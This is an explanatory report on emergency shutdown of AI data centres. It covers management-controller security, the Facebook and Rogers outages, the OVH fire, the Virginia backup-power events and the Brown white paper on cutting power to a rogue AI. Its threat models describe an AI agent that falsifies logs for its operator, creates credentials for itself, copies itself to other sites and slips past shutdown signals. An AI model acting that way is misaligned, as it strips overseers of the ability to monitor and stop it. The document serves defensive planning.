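All of this still requires full administrator rights on the host, and operators can disable the link on many servers. Moore notes that companies renting out whole servers already do so because their customers have full control of the host. A cluster operator worried about rogue AI is in a similar position and can take the same step.

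### The same command in the wrong hands

A compromised controller is worse than no controller, because an intruder can use it to watch the server's screen, type commands, change the firmware and boot the server from other software. For an AI developer, the most likely harm may be the theft of a model or interference with its training, neither of which requires turning anything off.

Cutting the power is much simpler. An attacker who sent a forced power-off to every server in a training cluster would destroy all the work since the last checkpoint, and could repeat the attack whenever the servers came back. Moore examined the privilege levels written into controller firmware and found that, on 24 of 25 product lines, power control required only the "operator" level, which is below administrator. This is useful for emergencies, because the people on duty can have a login that turns servers off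 but cannot change firmware. It also means that a thief who steals one of these limited logins has enough to cause an outage. (Moore read the levels in the firmware. Whether each device enforces them is a separate question.)

An operator with thousands of servers needs some way to restart the ones that crash. Without management controllers, it would install something similar, so their exposure is not an argument for removing them. Most of the attack surface already exists, whether or not anyone plans to use the controllers as an AI off-switch.

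An emergency plan might add centralization, because stopping a cluster quickly requires one person or program to be able to reach every controller at once. That ability is more valuable to an attacker than access to any single controller. The risk seems worth taking if the operator protects the central system well, since the alternative in an emergency is technicians walking from rack to rack. But if the operator leaves default passwords in place, a fast way to turn everything off mostly helps extortionists.

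### Hardening advice and its limits

In June 2023, NSA and CISA advised organizations to protect controller passwords, keep controllers on a separate part of the network, update their firmware and watch for unauthorized changes. A CISA order from the same month, Binding Operational Directive 23-02, gives US federal agencies 14 days to take an exposed management interface off the internet or put strict access controls in front of it. NVIDIA recommends much the same steps. It also advises customers to ask how their suppliers build and test controller firmware, and to insist on the standard memory protections that NVIDIA's researchers found missing.

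Moore recommends six measures, in order of priority. The first is to turn off IPMI wherever the product allows it, and the second is to close the link between host and controller. The third is to give each controller a unique username and password, because an outsider who cannot guess the username cannot obtain password-derived data to crack. The fourth, a stronger form of the first, is to manage servers only through Redfish. The last two are to put each controller on its own network segment, so that one compromised controller cannot attack the next, and to use a dedicated management port.

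These steps would stop most of the attacks in the survey. A shutdown plan loses very little by turning off IPMI, because Redfish sends the power command through the same controller. Redfish is the better standard, but relying on it is not a complete fix. The AMI flaw that CISA listed as exploited was in Redfish, and Moore's scan found Redfish on 84,765 internet machines, about twice as many as IPMI.

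Patching helps only after a maker has released a fix, and installing it can be awkward. On some Cisco network products, the controller's update comes only as part of an upgrade to the larger system, according to runZero's advice on a serious 2026 flaw. An operator with thousands of servers has to choose between updating them all quickly, which risks spreading a faulty version to every server, and updating in stages, which leaves some vulnerable for longer.

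Monitoring is weaker still. Michael Katchinskiy, Lava's head of security research, points out that most security tools watch the operating system and the programs running on it, not the controller. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* adds that it is often unclear whether the hardware team or the security team is responsible for controllers. Even a team that does monitor them may miss an intruder with a valid login, because a power-off command from the intruder looks just like one from the operator. Eclypsium's researchers described a similar problem to SecurityBrief when discussing recent attacks on the software that manages firewalls and other network equipment, saying that a breach of such software can resemble routine administration.

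The advice also assumes that the main goal is to keep people out, but an off-switch has to let authorized people in quickly during an emergency. Unique logins for 12,500 controllers need a password store, and separate network segments need a gateway that can reach them all. runZero recommends putting a secure remote connection in front of any controller that an operator cannot isolate completely. Like a shared login directory, the password store, gateway or remote connection could fail in the same emergency and lock out the operator as well as the attacker.

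## When the backup network failed too: Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost contact with all of its data centers at once, and the out-of-band network that should have let engineers back in was also down. Although the company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, ran both the servers and the network that linked them, it needed about six hours to restore its services. No attacker was involved, and in a post the same day Facebook (2021) blamed its own faulty configuration change.

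### One command

Facebook's data centers exchange data over a private "backbone", tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. The backbone also carries users' requests from small local facilities to the large buildings where most of the computing happens. Engineers often take part of it offline for repairs. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command during one of these repairs to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

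A second failure followed automatically. The small facilities also run Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Other networks can find a name server only while its facility advertises a route to it, and Facebook had programmed each facility to withdraw the route if it lost contact with the data centers. That rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users can then go to a healthy one. On October 4 every facility lost contact at the same time, so they all withdrew their routes and nobody could reach the name servers, although they were still running.

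Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare timed the outage from outside Facebook's network in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, which was Monday morning in California. By 15:58 the routes to the name servers had gone. Facebook's network became active again at around 21:00, and facebook.com worked again at 21:20, about five and a half hours after it had vanished. The apps took a little longer to recover, and Richard (2022), a Meta engineer, put the whole outage at about six hours in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* found connection errors around the world before the name servers disappeared and for some time after they returned, which independently supports Facebook's account of the order of events.

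### Getting into the buildings

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centers over the ordinary network or the out-of-band one. Many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages were also broken because they needed the name servers. Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. Part of it may have run over the backbone, or it may have needed the same name servers. Either dependency would have been enough to cause the failure.

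Facebook then sent engineers to its data centers, where security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access. Staff had to activate special access procedures before the engineers could start work. Facebook did not say how long this delayed them or whether the door systems depended on the failed network.

Facebook argued that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That tradeoff seems right for a social network, but less obviously so for an off-switch, which exists only for rare events. However, the same security measures would also keep out a saboteur who wanted to use the switch or disable it.

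Someone sent to stop a cluster would have an easier job than Facebook's engineers, who had to find and repair a fault. Repairs like that take specialists with working logins, while a technician with a key can open a breaker. But getting to the site and through its doors would take just as long.

Most of the machines seem to have stayed on throughout. Power use at individual data centers reportedly fell by tens of megawatts, presumably because idle servers draw less electricity. An AI training run inside one building might not have slowed at all, since its accelerators exchange data over the building's own network. The outage therefore locked the operator out while leaving the computers running, a situation that an off-switch has to prevent.

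Once the backbone was working, Facebook restored its services gradually, partly because a surge of traffic might have crashed them again. Power use had also dropped, and a sudden return to full power could have endangered "everything from electrical systems to caches" (temporary stores of frequently used data). The risk would be greater at an AI campus that had been completely off, since the largest draw around a thousand megawatts. An operator unsure whether a campus can restart safely has one more reason to hesitate before shutting it down.

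### Rogers, nine months later

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, made a similar mistake on July 8, 2022. Its mobile, home and business services all used one core network. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff cleaning up the settings on some of its routers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The resulting flood of data overwhelmed the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 9-1-1. Rogers was still restoring connections the next morning, about 26 hours later.

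Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that a safeguard had failed at Rogers too. The company first rated its seven-stage upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating as the early stages succeeded. By the sixth stage the change was rated low risk, so it did not need laboratory testing first.

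Rogers' management network ran over the core network that it was supposed to help repair. When the core failed, engineers working remotely lost the management network too, and the operations center had no backup connection from another company. The engineers could not easily phone one another either, because most were Rogers customers. A few had rivals' SIM cards under an emergency agreement from 2015, according to IT World Canada, but Rogers had to send out more by hand.

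Staff reached the operations center 2 hours and 7 minutes after the mistake, and the extra SIM cards went out to remote sites after nearly five hours. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers confirmed in its *Response to RFIs* (2022), a letter to the CRTC, that its team had to restore network access before it could begin looking for the fault.

Besides losing access, Rogers's engineers at first suspected the wrong change, because the company had made several that night and they didn't have the error logs from the failed routers. A better management network would have given them the logs sooner, but they would still have had to work out which change to undo.

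Xona Partners recommended that telecommunications companies separate the management network from the data network physically and logically, and that they buy backup connections from other carriers for operations centers and critical remote sites. It also recommended that key staff carry other companies' SIM cards and that companies rehearse large failures, not only discuss them, since Rogers' own drills had not revealed that the operations center lacked a backup connection. Rogers has since built a separate management network and added outside connections, and Xona Partners judged Rogers' measures satisfactory.

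Regulators have been slower to turn this advice into rules. The CRTC (2025) opened a consultation on minimum standards, which could make backup routes for network management compulsory. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026) was still filing its reply in August 2026, and noted that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, accepts more than one technical approach. In its *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers*, Ofcom asks companies only to consider an out-of-band network. It points out that without one, engineers might need days to drive to every site if a bad change cuts off many scattered locations.

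A data center campus is much more compact, but travel time still matters if trained people are not already there. If technicians took as long to arrive as Rogers' staff did, and ten of them then switched off 100,000 GPUs rack by rack at the pace assumed earlier, the last rack would go off almost four and a half hours after the alarm. Keeping trained people on site at all hours would cut that time by about half.

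### Looking for hidden dependencies

Three years before the outage, *RFC 8368* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018), a technical document for internet engineers, warned that managing a network over its own connections creates "circular dependencies", because people's work can accidentally break the connection they are using. These dependencies are hard to see on a diagram, but engineers can look for them by asking what would still work if the ordinary network disappeared.

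Separate cables at the servers do not give the backup network an independent route if they all lead to the same core network, as they did at Rogers. A connection from another carrier avoids this problem unless that carrier rents part of its route from the first.

Name services are easier to overlook. An operator's shutdown program might have a working path to 12,500 management controllers but be unable to look up their addresses. Ofcom expects companies to run the name service for their internal equipment separately from the one their customers use, so that a failure in one does not spread to the other.

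Logins can fail in the same way. Rogers' engineers lost the company's virtual private network, the encrypted connection staff use to reach internal systems remotely, and Rogers took 19 hours to restore employees' access to it. Neither Rogers nor Facebook reported trouble with a central login directory, but a directory on the ordinary network would have been unreachable in both outages.

Staff need to hear about the emergency, travel to the site and get inside. The weak point was phones at Rogers and physical security at Facebook.

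Neither outage tested the power supply, because the electricity stayed on, but a shutdown would test it. If the power distribution unit (PDU) that feeds the servers also feeds the management network's switches, an operator who turns it off can no longer see which machines have stopped.

Meta has run into a software version of this problem. It had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data center or a whole region (a group of data centers that share power and network connections) offline, but before 2021 it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. Its tests now go further, and *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how engineers cut the power to an entire region without preparation. They began with new regions that were not yet in use and worked up to large ones running AI workloads. These tests come closer to a fleet-wide shutdown drill than the power-saving experiment described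 earlier, although Meta cuts the power supply instead of using the management controllers. Meta gave no times for the tests.

While preparing for the tests, the engineers found a problem they call a "boomerang". Meta's software signals services to shut down when their region loses power. The signals also shut down the software that managed this process, so some services never received a signal and nothing was left to stop them. Meta fixed this by letting the managing software ignore power-related shutdown signals. That works well for a company that wants an orderly recovery, but it would be risky for an AI off-switch because a rogue workload that got into the exempt software could ignore the signals too.

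Dependencies can also return to a system that once had none. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in which a bug made a scheduler stop jobs that should have kept running, including a service the scheduler itself relied on. The scheduler broke, and engineers could not undo the faulty change in the usual way. Meta had intended to keep such services under a different scheduler, but no one had noticed an exception. A separate recovery tool got the scheduler running again, and only one data center was affected because Meta introduces changes in stages. The team now holds mandatory drills with the tool, since engineers rarely need it and might otherwise struggle to use it in an emergency.

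An inspection on the day a cluster opens is therefore weak evidence that its off-switch will still be independent of the ordinary network a year later. Deliberately disconnecting that network and then trying to switch off some servers would be much better evidence. Such a test is disruptive and a little frightening, which is probably why Meta started with regions that nobody was using.

### When a lost connection means stop

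Facebook and Rogers needed their management networks to restore services, whereas the operator of an AI cluster would need one to shut it down. If the connection fails, an order to stop can't get through, but a dead-man's switch stops the cluster automatically when the connection is lost. Many industrial safety systems also stop the equipment when they detect a fault.

Stopping by default removes the worst feature of the Facebook outage, because nobody could keep the machines running by cutting the operator off. But it would have made the accident far more damaging. Facebook's name servers already followed a similar rule, and it took the company off the internet. If every server had also needed permission to keep running, and that permission had traveled over the network that failed, one mistaken command would have shut down every server in every Facebook data center. The engineers would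 then have had to restart them all with the permission channel still broken.

Under Nitzberg's proposal of one permission message a minute, both outages would have stopped the chips almost immediately. Longer-lasting permissions would let a cluster survive short interruptions, but a rogue workload could also keep running until they expired. A chip would have needed permission lasting about six hours to run through Facebook's outage, and more than a day to run through Rogers'.

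## Cutting the power: Strasbourg in 2021 and Northern Virginia in 2024

An operator who has lost the management network can still cut the electricity, which requires no login and works even if the servers don't respond to commands. This is harder than it sounds because engineers design data centers to keep running when the supply fails.

During a data center fire in Strasbourg in 2021, it took at least an hour and a half to cut the power, even though the staff, the firefighters and the electricity company all wanted it off. In Northern Virginia in 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid within a minute and a half and switched to their own backup power.

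### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and the site's main switchgear, a set of large breakers, divides the supply among the buildings. Inside a building, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and then power distribution units (PDUs) to the racks. Power shelves in each rack convert it to low-voltage direct current, and small regulators beside each chip lower the voltage again.

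| Where the circuit opens | Who can usually open it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility substation | The utility, often remotely | The whole site, on batteries and then generators |
| Main switchgear | The data center operator | The same, unless staff also disable the generators |
| Output of a UPS | The operator | Anything with a second UPS |
| PDU | The operator, on site or remotely | Servers with a second feed or a battery in the rack |
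| Rack disconnect or power shelves | The operator | All the other racks |

The batteries and generators explain most of the right-hand column. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three kinds of UPS in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS has a bank of batteries and typically supports 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. A decentralized system has many small units in the racks, each of 3 to 4 kilowatts. The third kind stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

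The batteries take over instantly but only have to last until the backup generators are running. The generators can supply the site for as long as they have fuel. Many data centers store enough diesel for a day or more and can have more delivered.

To stop the computing at once, someone has to open the circuit between the last battery and the chips. A cut further upstream works only if someone also deals with the stored energy and the generators. Only people who work for the data center operator can make the quick cut. The utility, the only outsider in the table, can cut power only where doing so has the least effect.

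### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off control is a fixed button or switch that cuts the electricity to a computer room. In the United States, the rules for it are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states have adopted. Article 645 lets builders use simpler wiring in computer rooms, for example under raised floors, if they add extra safety features. One is a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone, with controls that authorized staff and firefighters can easily reach. Another is a way to shut off the room's dedicated air conditioning, so that it does not feed a fire or spread smoke.

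If the room has a UPS, the emergency power-off control must also disconnect the battery from the equipment it feeds. This makes emergency power-off much more effective than cutting power at the substation. The control is also usually a simple wired circuit, so it should work when the management network is down and be hard for software to block.

Many computer rooms have no emergency shutoff button. Article 645 is optional, and an operator who follows the ordinary wiring rules instead can leave the button out. The code also exempts some critical computer rooms if they have good fire protection, an approved shutdown procedure and qualified staff on duty at all hours to meet firefighters. Operators have good reason to want the exemption, because pressing the button by mistake shuts down the whole room.

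An emergency power-off is the closest thing in an ordinary building to a single switch for stopping a rogue workload. But the code is written for fires, which start in one place, so each control covers only a room or a zone. A campus with thousands of racks would have many such controls, and staff would have to reach all of them or know which ones cut power to the workload.

### Strasbourg, March 10, 2021

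The French company OVHcloud was operating four buildings at its Strasbourg site. Two 20-kilovolt lines supplied them, with diesel generators and rooms of lead-acid batteries as backup. At about 00:35, fires started almost simultaneously in two rooms of the building called SBG2, one in a UPS and the other in the batteries connected to it.

The firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the local fire service describing electric arcs more than a meter long around the power room door.

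BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the French state's investigation of the fire, gives a timeline. The fire service alerted the electricity company at 00:52, and the order to cut the site's supply came at 00:58. OVH's staff disabled the backup power for SBG2 at 01:13. The electricity company's crew arrived at 01:27, and a minute later OVH's staff disabled the backup power for the other three buildings. At 01:50 the company cut the supply remotely from a substation upstream of the site. At 02:14 there was still current in SBG2, which by then was completely on fire.

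Official estimates of when the power was off differ by almost an hour. BEA-RI concludes that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30, which was 92 minutes after the order. The fire service's report puts the disconnection at 03:28, two and a half hours after the order, according to *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, Donelan's (2022) summary for a mailing list of network engineers. The firefighters said that even then there was current in the inverters, the part of a UPS that turns battery power into alternating current.

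TechRadar's figure of "two hours" roughly matches the time from the electricity crew's arrival, which the fire service put at 01:20, to 03:28. DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* says the company cut the supply at 01:30, but BEA-RI's report twice gives the time as 01:50.

BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no master switch that people could reach safely during a fire. Before setting out, the electricity company concluded that its crew could not cut the power at the small substation that fed SBG2, because the substation belonged to OVH. By the time the crew arrived, the fire was also too close to the substation.

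The generators would have started automatically as soon as the grid supply failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then had to run down, which took about 20 minutes by BEA-RI's estimate, though nobody had a precise figure that night. OVH had no emergency procedure for making the site electrically safe, and the fire service had no plan of the site prepared in advance.

The fire caused much of the delay. If a rogue AI had been the problem, OVH's technicians could have walked up to the substation and opened the breakers, so 92 minutes may overstate the time needed at a site with willing staff. In other respects Strasbourg was an easy case. It was small by the standards of AI campuses, a guard and two technicians were there from the start, and nobody had any reason to resist. Even so, shutting off its three separate sources of power required people who knew the site, and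 a utility crew or police officer acting without the operator's help would not have that knowledge.

After the fire, which took about 3.6 million websites offline, OVH (2022) told the investigators that it was introducing emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and had rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could understand them. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that customers in parts of a site that an incident had not reached could keep their power. Zoned cut-offs would make it easier to shut down one AI customer's servers in a shared building, as long as the operator knew which zone they were in.

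### Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line there. Automatic controls disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to reconnect it, as they would after a temporary fault such as a lightning strike. Because this fault was permanent, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lowered the voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

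About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls had moved the load to backup power, and NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

Most UPS units with batteries return to grid power within moments of the voltage recovering. But many of these data centers also had a control that counts voltage dips to detect an unreliable grid. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it keeps the site on backup power until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

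That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the power used by New Carlisle, the largest AI campus in the world. If the data centers' backup systems worked as designed, their equipment ran for hours without the grid.

The customers disconnected themselves in this incident, so it did not test what happens when a utility disconnects them. But a UPS responds to the loss of voltage, whatever the cause. If the utility had opened its breakers instead, the same batteries and generators would most likely have taken over, and the computing would have continued largely unaffected until the fuel ran out.

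AI sites may be somewhat easier than ordinary data centers to stop by cutting grid power. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint, so a developer might decide that backup generators for the whole cluster are not worth the money. Cutting the grid connection would shut down any part of the cluster without backup. An outsider would need to know in advance which sites lacked full backup.

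### What sudden load loss does to the grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a large load vanishes, generators briefly produce more power than is being used and speed up, which raises the frequency of the alternating current. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Generators throttle back automatically, but those already at their minimum output cannot go lower, which Power Magazine describes as a difficulty for grid operators.

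In July 2024 the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, peaked at 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when lines are heavily loaded. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid. It was more worried about the future because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not of a large group of customers.

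A bigger loss followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, 2,970 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of data centers, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on its system at the time. It brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows.

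Demand on the grid drops by the same amount however the servers stop, so a fast shutdown through management controllers would have this effect too. A grid as large as PJM's appears well able to absorb the loss of one campus of about a thousand megawatts, especially if the operator gives warning so that generators can ramp down in step. Shutting down several neighboring campuses at once would be riskier. The July 2026 loss equaled fewer than four sites the size of New Carlisle, and anyone who gained control of a shutdown system covering that many sites could use it to attack the grid.

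NERC warns that large loads could also cause problems if they all return at once, and it advises grid operators to agree with their biggest customers on how fast they may reconnect.

Regulators want data centers to stop disconnecting from the grid during brief faults. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads and submit the first by December 31. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027. Those rules should make accidental transfers to backup power rarer, but they would not prevent a data center from switching to its generators after a utility had cut it off permanently.

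### The Brown University white paper

Colgan and colleagues studied whether US authorities could stop a rogue AI by cutting its electricity. They describe a sequence of six steps and explain what could go wrong at each one.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company deploying the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
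| 2. Disconnecting it from networks and revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network companies and the data center's landlord | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
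| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, it cannot act, the AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved.

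The scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on rented space in a shared data center. The model's developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

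The scenario is plausible, but it fits poorly with the paper's assumption that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. An agent with access to hundreds of organizations has had weeks to look for other computers. It might still be unable to move if the model is too large to run on a hospital's computers and the agent cannot copy the model's files. Both conditions may hold today for the largest models, but a smaller model could run in many more places.

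The paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and unsettled questions about the law and which institution should act. As evidence on backup power, it cites two recent events in which data centers kept running without the grid. These are probably the Virginia transfers of July 2024 and July 2026, though PJM also recorded one of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. Colgan and colleagues describe the grid connections in their two events as "severed", which could suggest that a utility cut them, but in Virginia the data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid.

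The paper finds that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut an AI system's power. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away. Getting a court order might take long enough for the AI system to copy itself to another site.

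Heatmap calls the problem primarily legal. The events in Virginia suggest that this understates the technical side, because a utility with full legal authority would still have had to contend with the data centers' backup generators. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". A legal order would achieve more if it went to the data center operator, who can open the circuit downstream of the batteries. This is the fourth step of the ladder, and Colgan and colleagues accept that a court order could overcome an operator's refusal there, given time. They also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The bill now before Congress is the main example of a proposed federal shutdown order.

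### Orders to leave the grid

US authorities can already get data centers off the grid when electricity is short. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October let a power distributor tell its largest customers to switch to backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

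These orders do not contradict the Brown paper, because they are meant to free up electricity on the assumption that the computers will keep working.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sounds closer to an off-switch. It covers customers on the state's main grid that need 75 megawatts or more. Those connecting after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during "firm load shed", when a grid operator disconnects customers as a last resort to prevent a wider collapse. Earlier in an emergency, the grid operator can require large customers with substantial backup generation to run it or reduce their demand.

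Both duties concern only the electricity that a site takes from the grid, so a data center can comply in full by moving everything to its own generators, without stopping any computing. The law does create a tested remote means of disconnecting new large sites, which would be useful in an AI emergency. But stopping a rogue workload this way would also require turning off the generators, and the law gives nobody the power to do that.

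### Sites with their own power plants

Some new AI campuses will barely use the grid, because developers do not want to wait years for a connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centers that intend to generate at least some of their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. It also cites Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, which tracks 12 projects that would rely mainly on on-site power. Their announced capacity totals about 10.6 gigawatts, or nearly 900 megawatts each on average.

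Announced capacity tends to overstate what gets built. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of what companies have forecast for off-grid sites will never be built, and New Mexico has rejected a gas pipeline that Oracle needed for a 2.5-gigawatt campus. Sites can also connect to the grid later, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with its Colossus 1 data center, which first ran on mobile gas turbines.

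A utility has no breaker to open at a campus that never connects to the grid. Officials could order the gas supplier to close the pipeline, but the campus may be able to keep running on backup generators. A small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

On-site power plants make shutdown easier for a willing operator and harder for anyone else, because the operator, or a contractor working for it, controls the whole supply. The operator doesn't have to wait for a utility crew the way OVH did.

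### Finding the system and confirming that it is off

Before anyone can cut the power, they have to find the machines running the rogue AI, as Barnett and colleagues pointed out. The Brown paper adds that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A rogue system could therefore run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could have trained it.

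Electricity use is a good way to find a giant training site but not a single copy of a model. A copy running on one server in NVIDIA's Rubin layout would draw about 28 kilowatts, or roughly 1/37,000 of the power available at New Carlisle. At the substation meter, that would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in demand.

A successful cut also leaves copies at other sites running. Axios notes that powerful AI systems already run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Someone would also have to find and stop any copy in another company's data center, and US authorities have no direct power over copies abroad. An agent that notices one site losing power might respond by spreading further. Cutting power to every known site at once would reduce that risk, but it requires more coordination and puts more strain on the grid.

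The final task is to check that the machines have stopped. Grid draw, one of the signs that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, is weak evidence by itself. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of data center load was missing from the grid's meters for hours while the equipment ran on backup power, so an inspector who looked only at those meters would have concluded that the equipment was off.

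Heat is a better sign that servers are running, because they turn nearly all their electricity into heat, whatever its source. Generators are also hard to hide. Neighbors of the off-grid site in Virginia complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise while it ran on diesel. Batteries lack these signs, but they run down quickly. In Strasbourg, the building still had current 24 minutes after the electricity company cut the supply, so an inspector should wait at least that long before relying on a reading from outside.

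## An attack on a shutdown system: Triton in 2017

Chemical plants have had dedicated shutdown systems for decades, and engineers have published standards for how reliable they must be. In 2017 intruders broke into the shutdown system at a Saudi refinery and installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers that were supposed to stop the plant in an emergency.

Engineers call this kind of system a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, controllers, and valves or switches that stop all or part of a plant when a reading such as pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues cite it as their example of a widely used, standardized emergency shutdown in industry, which makes it a natural precedent for AI kill switches. A safety instrumented system also acts without waiting for human approval, which is why E&E News, an energy news service, compares the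 Saudi refinery's controllers to a home circuit breaker.

### How engineers make a shutdown dependable

The safety controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant day to day. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an industrial security company's early analysis of the attack, explains that the safety controllers usually operate equipment that prevents the ordinary control system from continuing to operate. They need this power because the ordinary system may be contributing to the danger. An out-of-band switch bypasses a server's operating system for much the same reason.

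Engineers also design the system to stop the plant when something breaks. In a common arrangement, a valve stays open only while it receives a signal, and a spring closes it if the signal or power is lost. Data centers do the opposite and switch to backup power to keep running. Of the AI off-switches described so far, only the dead-man's switch works like the valve.

Regular testing matters because many faults are invisible. A seized valve looks like a working one until someone tests it or it has to operate. Suppose a pressure sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. Each fault lasts about six months on average before a test finds it, so the sensor is out of action about 1% of the time (0.02 faults a year × 0.5 years). With a test only every five years, the figure would be nearly 5%.

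The international standard IEC 61508 grades these systems by the probability that they fail to act when needed, known as the probability of failure on demand. It has four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
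| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, engineers estimate how risky the plant would be without the system and compare that with the risk they are willing to accept. If even level 4 would not be enough, they have to add another safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve.

### Two out of three

Plants often use three sensors where one would do, and stop when at least two of them report danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being broken when the pressure rises. The system then fails only if two or all three are broken:

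3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor, and it falls within level 3. A real rating would also cover the controller and the valves. One faulty sensor also can't stop the plant. If any one of the three could stop it, the chance of missing a real danger would fall to 1 in a million, but there would be about three times as many false alarms as with one sensor.

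The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but three sensors from one factory may share a defect, or one technician may set all three wrongly. Engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. In the simplest version of the model, a shared failure disables all three sensors at once.

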